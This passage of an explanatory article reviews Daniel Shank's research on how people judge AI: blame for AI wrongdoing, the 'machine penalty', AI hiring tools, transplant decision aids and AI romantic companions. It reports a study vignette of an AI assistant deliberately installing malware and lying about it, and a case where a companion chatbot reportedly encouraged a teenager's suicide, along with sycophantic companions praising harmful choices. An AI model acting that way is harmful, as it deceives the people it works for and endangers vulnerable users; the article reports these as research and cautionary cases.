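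Corion doesn't exist, so these experiments show how people respond when a researcher tells them that an AI can feel. People using a real chatbot have to decide for themselves whether it can feel, and many will not believe that it can, even if it claims to.

### Which AI people have in mind

Shank's studies of AI wrongdoing from 2018 to 2022 all predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Joo's studies, which ran in January and February 2022, also predate it. Many of the machines in these studies were single-purpose programs, and newer work suggests that people judge different AI systems very differently.

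Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 people to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, such as a rock, a cat and a corporation. One measure combined how wrong it would be for each to harm someone and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. On a scale from 0 to 100, a Tesla Full Self-Driving car scored 55, about the same as a chimpanzee, and the Roomba robot vacuum scored 23. ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat, though people thought it no more capable of pleasure or pain than a rock.

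AI systems with more perceived agency and experience generally scored higher for moral responsibility, as Shank's research would suggest. But Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, had the most perceived agency and a fairly low moral responsibility score. People may give more weight to what a system could do to them, such as a self-driving car killing someone.

Ladak and colleagues chose participants to match the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Maninger and Shank recruited theirs from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In their second study, 60% of participants were men and the average age was under 35. The comparison between humans and machines is still fair for that group, but the averages may not apply to the wider public. Women rated the acts 0.23 points more wrong than men did, a larger gap than the 0.15 points between humans and machines.

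One machine's wrongdoing can also affect people's views of other machines. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) described an assistant, either an AI or a human, that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work and used the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In their second experiment, with 684 people, participants judged the AI assistant less harshly than the human one. But they also thought worse of AIs in general after reading about the AI, whereas the human's behaviour did not change their view of humans in general.

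## The machine penalty, AI at work and AI companions

Milder blame is one of several ways people seem to react less strongly to a machine than to a human who does the same thing. In *The Machine Penalty*, Shank (2025) argues that these reactions are related, and that people tend to give less weight to an outcome from an AI than to a similar one from a human, whether it is advice, a song or a conversation.

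### Causes and effects

According to Shank, the penalty has two kinds of cause. One is how people compare an AI with a human in appearance, identity, behaviour, mind and essence (roughly, what a thing is deep down, regardless of how it looks or acts). A chatbot can write just like a person and still seem to lack something a person has. The other is the situation, because the penalty arises with decisions that are controllable, personal, important, subjective or moral. Choosing a restaurant is personal and subjective, so many people would rather ask a friend than a program, though few would object to a program doing their long division.

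According to Shank, people give less weight to an AI's advice, see its evaluations of people as less fair, blame it less for harm, value its art less and get less satisfaction from its company.

The word "penalty" doesn't fit some of these cases, since an AI that gets less blame than a human is being judged more leniently. One of Shank's own examples, the belief that an AI can't be as biased as a person when it denies someone a loan, also favours the machine, and it is in tension with the claim that people see AI evaluations as less fair. Both reactions "diminish" the AI in some sense, but a theory that covers both needs to predict which one will occur. The theory does exclude some results, so harsher judgments of machines that cause physical injury, for example, count against it.

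The word "similar" also matters because whether people prefer an AI or a human depends on the task. Shank says in Missouri S&T's *New psychology book examines how people compare AI versus humans* (2025) that people assume AIs will do better at objective tasks such as chess and data analysis, but often prefer humans for personal advice, such as career advice. Someone who takes a chess program's advice over a friend's may do so just because the program plays better. A fair test of the penalty therefore gives everyone the same advice and changes only its supposed source.

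Shank does not think the penalty is always a mistake, or even a prejudice. If people care only about a finished picture, he says, it shouldn't matter who or what made it. But if someone you care about painted it for you, part of its value lies in your relationship with that person, and he sees no reason to overcome that kind of penalty. He is more critical of the penalty when it applies to advice. An AI has never tasted food, but it can draw on everything people have written about food online, which may be more than a random person knows. People who ignore its advice merely because it is a machine could miss a good idea.

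The book does not appear to have any published reviews yet. Shank's experiments provide some evidence for its argument, and other researchers' experiments show where the argument may fail.

### Music with a human or AI label

Shank, Stefanik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Composer Bias*, ran three studies of music. In the first, participants rated how much they liked excerpts of electronic and classical music and guessed whether a human or an AI had composed each one. They liked the music less when they thought an AI had composed it, and they guessed AI more often when the music was electronic. Humans had composed every excerpt (The UCSD Guardian, *Can you tell AI music from human music*, 2026), so flaws in AI music can't explain the lower ratings, but participants may have guessed "AI" because they already disliked what they heard.

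In the second study, the researchers ruled out that possibility by telling participants who the composer was. All the music was electronic this time, and what participants were told made no difference to how much they liked it. The researchers suspected that electronic music sounds artificial anyway, so they used classical excerpts in the third study. Those participants liked the music less when they believed an AI had composed it.

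Their explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after the second study failed to show the effect. Putting both kinds of music in a single experiment with labels would test it better.

Pop music doesn't fit the pattern either. PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* describes an experiment in which participants heard eight 30-second excerpts from the choruses of songs. Four excerpts, chosen at random, were labeled as human and the other four as AI, with invented composers' names such as Victoria Moore and TuneSoft. The AI label caused no negative bias. This result is awkward for Shank's view that comparing humans with AI causes the penalty, because each participant heard music with both labels.

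Liking may be too narrow a measure, though. In a study of 399 people, Wu and Holmes (2026) found that listeners imagined fewer and less engaging stories for music they took to be AI-made. People think an AI has less intention to communicate than a human artist does, so they may feel more distant from an AI composer. Someone could enjoy a tune just as much when they think an AI made it and still get less out of it. That resembles Shank's painting example, except that the listener has never met the composer.

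### Hiring by AI

In *Trust and Procedural Justice Mediate the Effects of AI Hiring*, Babaee and Shank (2025) used an experimental survey in which students considered a hiring process run by either an AI or humans. The students found the AI process less trustworthy and less just, thought the organisation less attractive, and were less interested in applying.

Babaee and Shank suggest that applicants treat the hiring process as a clue to what the employer is like, and that a process without human contact gives a bad impression. They found the effect worked partly through trust and procedural justice (the fairness of how a decision is made, whatever the result). But some real applicants might put up with an AI interviewer if the salary were high enough.

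Women and men may also react differently to AI in hiring. Bournemouth University's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Resources Recruitment* reports four experiments on job applicants' views of recruitment in tourism and hospitality. Applicants generally saw human recruiters as more just, as Babaee and Shank's students did, but women favoured AI for screening résumés, and men were more receptive to AI interviews.

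Shank says the penalty may fade if people realise that machines can do as well as humans in the ways they care about. *Knowing how personnel selection algorithms compare* similarly proposes that people judge how far to trust a hiring algorithm partly by whether it hires more or fewer people from groups that have faced discrimination than human recruiters do. An employer with a good record could then win some trust by publishing it.

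In *How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?*, Getahun, Shank and colleagues (2025) studied hiring from the employer's side. According to Getahun's conference poster on the experiment, 600 participants acted as hiring managers and assessed a male or female candidate for the post of Chief Electrical Engineer. The AI's recommendation was raised, lowered or absent.

Raising the AI's recommendation made candidates seem more competent and likeable, and lowering it made them seem less so. But high AI scores helped men more than women, and participants with more sexist attitudes gave female candidates lower ratings. This is a problem for employers who hope AI will remove bias from hiring, because even if a system gives a man and a woman the same high score, a manager may give the man more credit for it. Getahun and colleagues call these findings preliminary.

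### When people follow the machine

The AI clearly influenced the hiring managers in that experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues found much stronger evidence that people follow AI advice, even when it is biased. In their experiment, 528 US participants screened applicants for 16 kinds of job, including nurse practitioner and housekeeper, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

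The applicants were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a moderately biased AI, participants favored whichever group its recommendations favored, white or non-white. With a severely biased AI, their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations.

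Under some conditions, the AI influenced even participants who thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant. A manager who calls AI advice worthless might still hire the candidate it ranks first, so it is risky to infer the AI's influence from people's attitudes toward it.

These results don't refute the machine penalty, because neither hiring experiment compared the AI with a human adviser. Participants might have followed a colleague's biased advice even more closely. But the results do show that if participants discounted the AI's advice because it came from a machine, they still gave it far too much weight.

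### What transplant staff want from an AI

In research on donated kidneys, Shank and Canfield's team asked the people who would use an AI system what they wanted from it, rather than replacing a human with an AI in a story.

For *Designing Explainable AI to Improve Human-AI Team Performance* (2024), Subramanian, Canfield and Shank held interviews and workshops over nine months with three groups involved in kidney transplantation, and showed them a mock-up of a decision aid. They used the discussions to guide a review of research on explainable AI, systems that give users information about how they work or why they made a particular prediction.

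The discussions covered when a prediction should appear, what information should come with it, and how much the system should adapt to the user and the case. Experts such as surgeons wanted little or no explanation in easy cases, but almost everyone wanted the option of seeing more, especially when an outcome was hard to predict. The review also found that explanations could increase users' trust without improving the decisions that the human and the AI made together, so an explanation may just make a bad prediction more convincing.

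In an earlier experiment, *Combining Uncertainty Information With AI Recommendations Supports Calibration With Domain Knowledge* (2023), the same researchers and a colleague tried giving people the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be right. Online participants identified plants and animals in pictures with help from an image-recognition program. The program's recommendations made them more accurate and more confident. Adding the probabilities improved accuracy further without raising confidence, and participants who knew more about the subject appropriately became less confident. The task is very different from deciding whether to accept a kidney, but in both cases the aim is for users to rely on the AI when it is likely to be right and question it when it isn't.

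*Understanding AI adoption in healthcare organisations* distinguishes an individual's willingness to use a system from an organisation's collective decision to adopt it. The collective decision also depends on the technology, the organisation and its environment, so a tool that surgeons trust may still go unused. The disagreements that Shank and his colleagues studied in organ procurement organisations were about this collective decision.

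Relatively few AI applications have reached routine practice in organ transplantation, according to the European Society for Organ Transplantation's *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*. Accuracy is not the main obstacle, at least for predicting patient outcomes. *Beyond generic principles* reports that machine-learning models consistently predict these outcomes better than the older scoring systems, but that integrating the models into an ethically governed system for allocating organs is far from complete.

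Some of this may have causes other than a machine penalty. A surgeon who rejects an AI's advice may discount it because it comes from a machine, but may also have information about the patient that the model lacks.

### The case against AI romance

Shank's work on AI companions has so far relied more on argument than on experiments. *Artificial Intimacy*, a three-page commentary by Shank, Koike and Loughnan (2025), raises three worries about romantic relationships with AIs. The AIs may be invasive suitors that interfere with relationships between people. They may be malicious advisers, whose harmful suggestions carry more weight because the user trusts them. They may also be tools of exploitation, if someone else uses that trust to manipulate the user.

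Orange's *The perilous charms of relational AIs*, an article on the commentary, gives the example of a Spanish artist who in 2024 married an AI-powered hologram after living with it for five years. Such cases show that people can form strong attachments to AI, but not that the AI displaced a human partner. The commentary itself calls for new psychological research on why and how people love machines.

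Some of that research has begun. The University of Missouri–St. Louis (2026) announced a $100,000 study of people who fall in love with AI. It will examine their brain responses and whether deliberate strategies can strengthen or weaken their feelings. OpenAI, which makes a popular chatbot, is funding the study.

In his 2025 TEDx talk, *The Harm of AI Romance*, Shank tells the story of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of increasingly intimate conversations with an AI companion on Character.AI. Shank says that the boy's sleep, self-esteem and friendships suffered during those months, and that the chatbot at first tried to dissuade him from suicide but later encouraged it.

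He then describes AI companions as "automatons" that sound human, "doppelgangers" that mirror the user's interests, "sycophants" that praise harmful decisions as readily as healthy ones, and "psychotics" that make up their own realities and treat everything as role play. His main point is that these characteristics can make someone fall in love and can also do harm. For example, constant encouragement is pleasant, but it can do harm when the user has a dangerous plan.

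The story shows how harm could come about, but not how often it does. It also doesn't show how much the chatbot contributed compared with everything else in the boy's life, since distress may lead someone to use a chatbot as well as result from using one. Shank says there are "many, many more" such stories but gives no figures.

*Technological folie à deux*, by other researchers, describes a similar mechanism involving sycophancy, role play and the imitation of humans. It describes the resulting suicides, violence and delusions as edge cases and focuses more on the user than Shank does. People with existing mental health conditions may be at greater risk, particularly if they are isolated or have trouble testing their beliefs against reality. Shank's four characteristics describe only the machine, so they don't explain why most users aren't harmed in these ways.

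### Researchers who see benefits

Some people would have no companion without an AI one. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Does loving an AI companion sound crazy* (2026) describes ElliQ, a talking robot that New York state has used to ease loneliness among older residents. Banks, a Syracuse University professor, told the newspaper that human relationships are a lot of work, if people can get into them at all. Choi, another researcher, found that patients enjoyed talking to bots more than to clinicians, partly because doctors never had enough time to listen.

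Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, accepts that the benefits are real but argues that they are limited and come with harms. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* classes reduced loneliness as an emerging finding where experiments or long-term studies support it, and as preliminary where the evidence comes from interviews or one-off surveys. It describes dependence and the displacement of human contact as documented in some groups, but reports that researchers have not yet measured how far companions cause them in the general population.

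So neither Shank nor his critics can say whether AI companions do more good than harm overall. The effect probably differs between a widow who talks to ElliQ and a teenager who stops seeing friends.

### Less satisfying, but hard to put down

Shank claims in his book that people find AI companionship less satisfying than similar human companionship, and he warns in his talk that they can become too attached to it. Both can be true. Someone might rate a conversation 8 out of 10 with a friend and 6 with an AI (the numbers are invented), but if the friend is free once a week and the AI is free every night, the AI may still get most of the person's time. In July 2026, Shank appeared on a podcast episode called "AI Companions Are Junk Food for Loneliness", according to Missouri S&T's *Shank discusses AI companions, loneliness on podcast* (2026). The comparison fits because people can eat too much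 junk food without thinking it better than a proper meal.

The penalty is also an average. BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds* cites a study in which 1 in 10 young people said conversations with AI were more satisfying than those with humans. Those young people apparently feel no penalty, and they may be the most likely to become dependent. But 1 in 3 said they would choose an AI over a human for a serious conversation, so this preference isn't limited to a few unusual users. They may be choosing privacy or freedom from judgment, which a friend can't always offer.

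There is more tension in what Shank wants people to do. He would like them to drop the penalty on AI advice, which rests on prejudice, but he also wants them to remember that an AI romantic companion has no real motivations, interests or beliefs, which amounts to keeping the penalty. His painting example can reconcile the two, because the value of a relationship depends on who the other party is, while the value of a restaurant recommendation does not.

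Such reminders might not work, since the artist who married a hologram presumably already knew what it was. To test this, researchers would have to follow people for months, remind some of them that their companion is a machine, and measure both how satisfied they are and how much they depend on it.

### Regulation

In the TEDx talk, Shank says that, as with social media, "we've prioritized engagement over ethics and features over safety." He calls for better guardrails, especially to protect children, through public demand, company incentives and government regulation, though he doesn't propose a particular law. He also wants more education and research, and asks families to make their own choices about AI companions, as they do about video games.

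Lawmakers have since become much more active. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills introduced in US legislatures that year, 16 of which became law. Psychiatric Times (2026) reported that Character.AI has also limited what users under 18 can do.

Shank's published views concern how people perceive AI and form relationships with it. He does not appear to have taken a public position on the wider risks of advanced AI, such as loss of human control.
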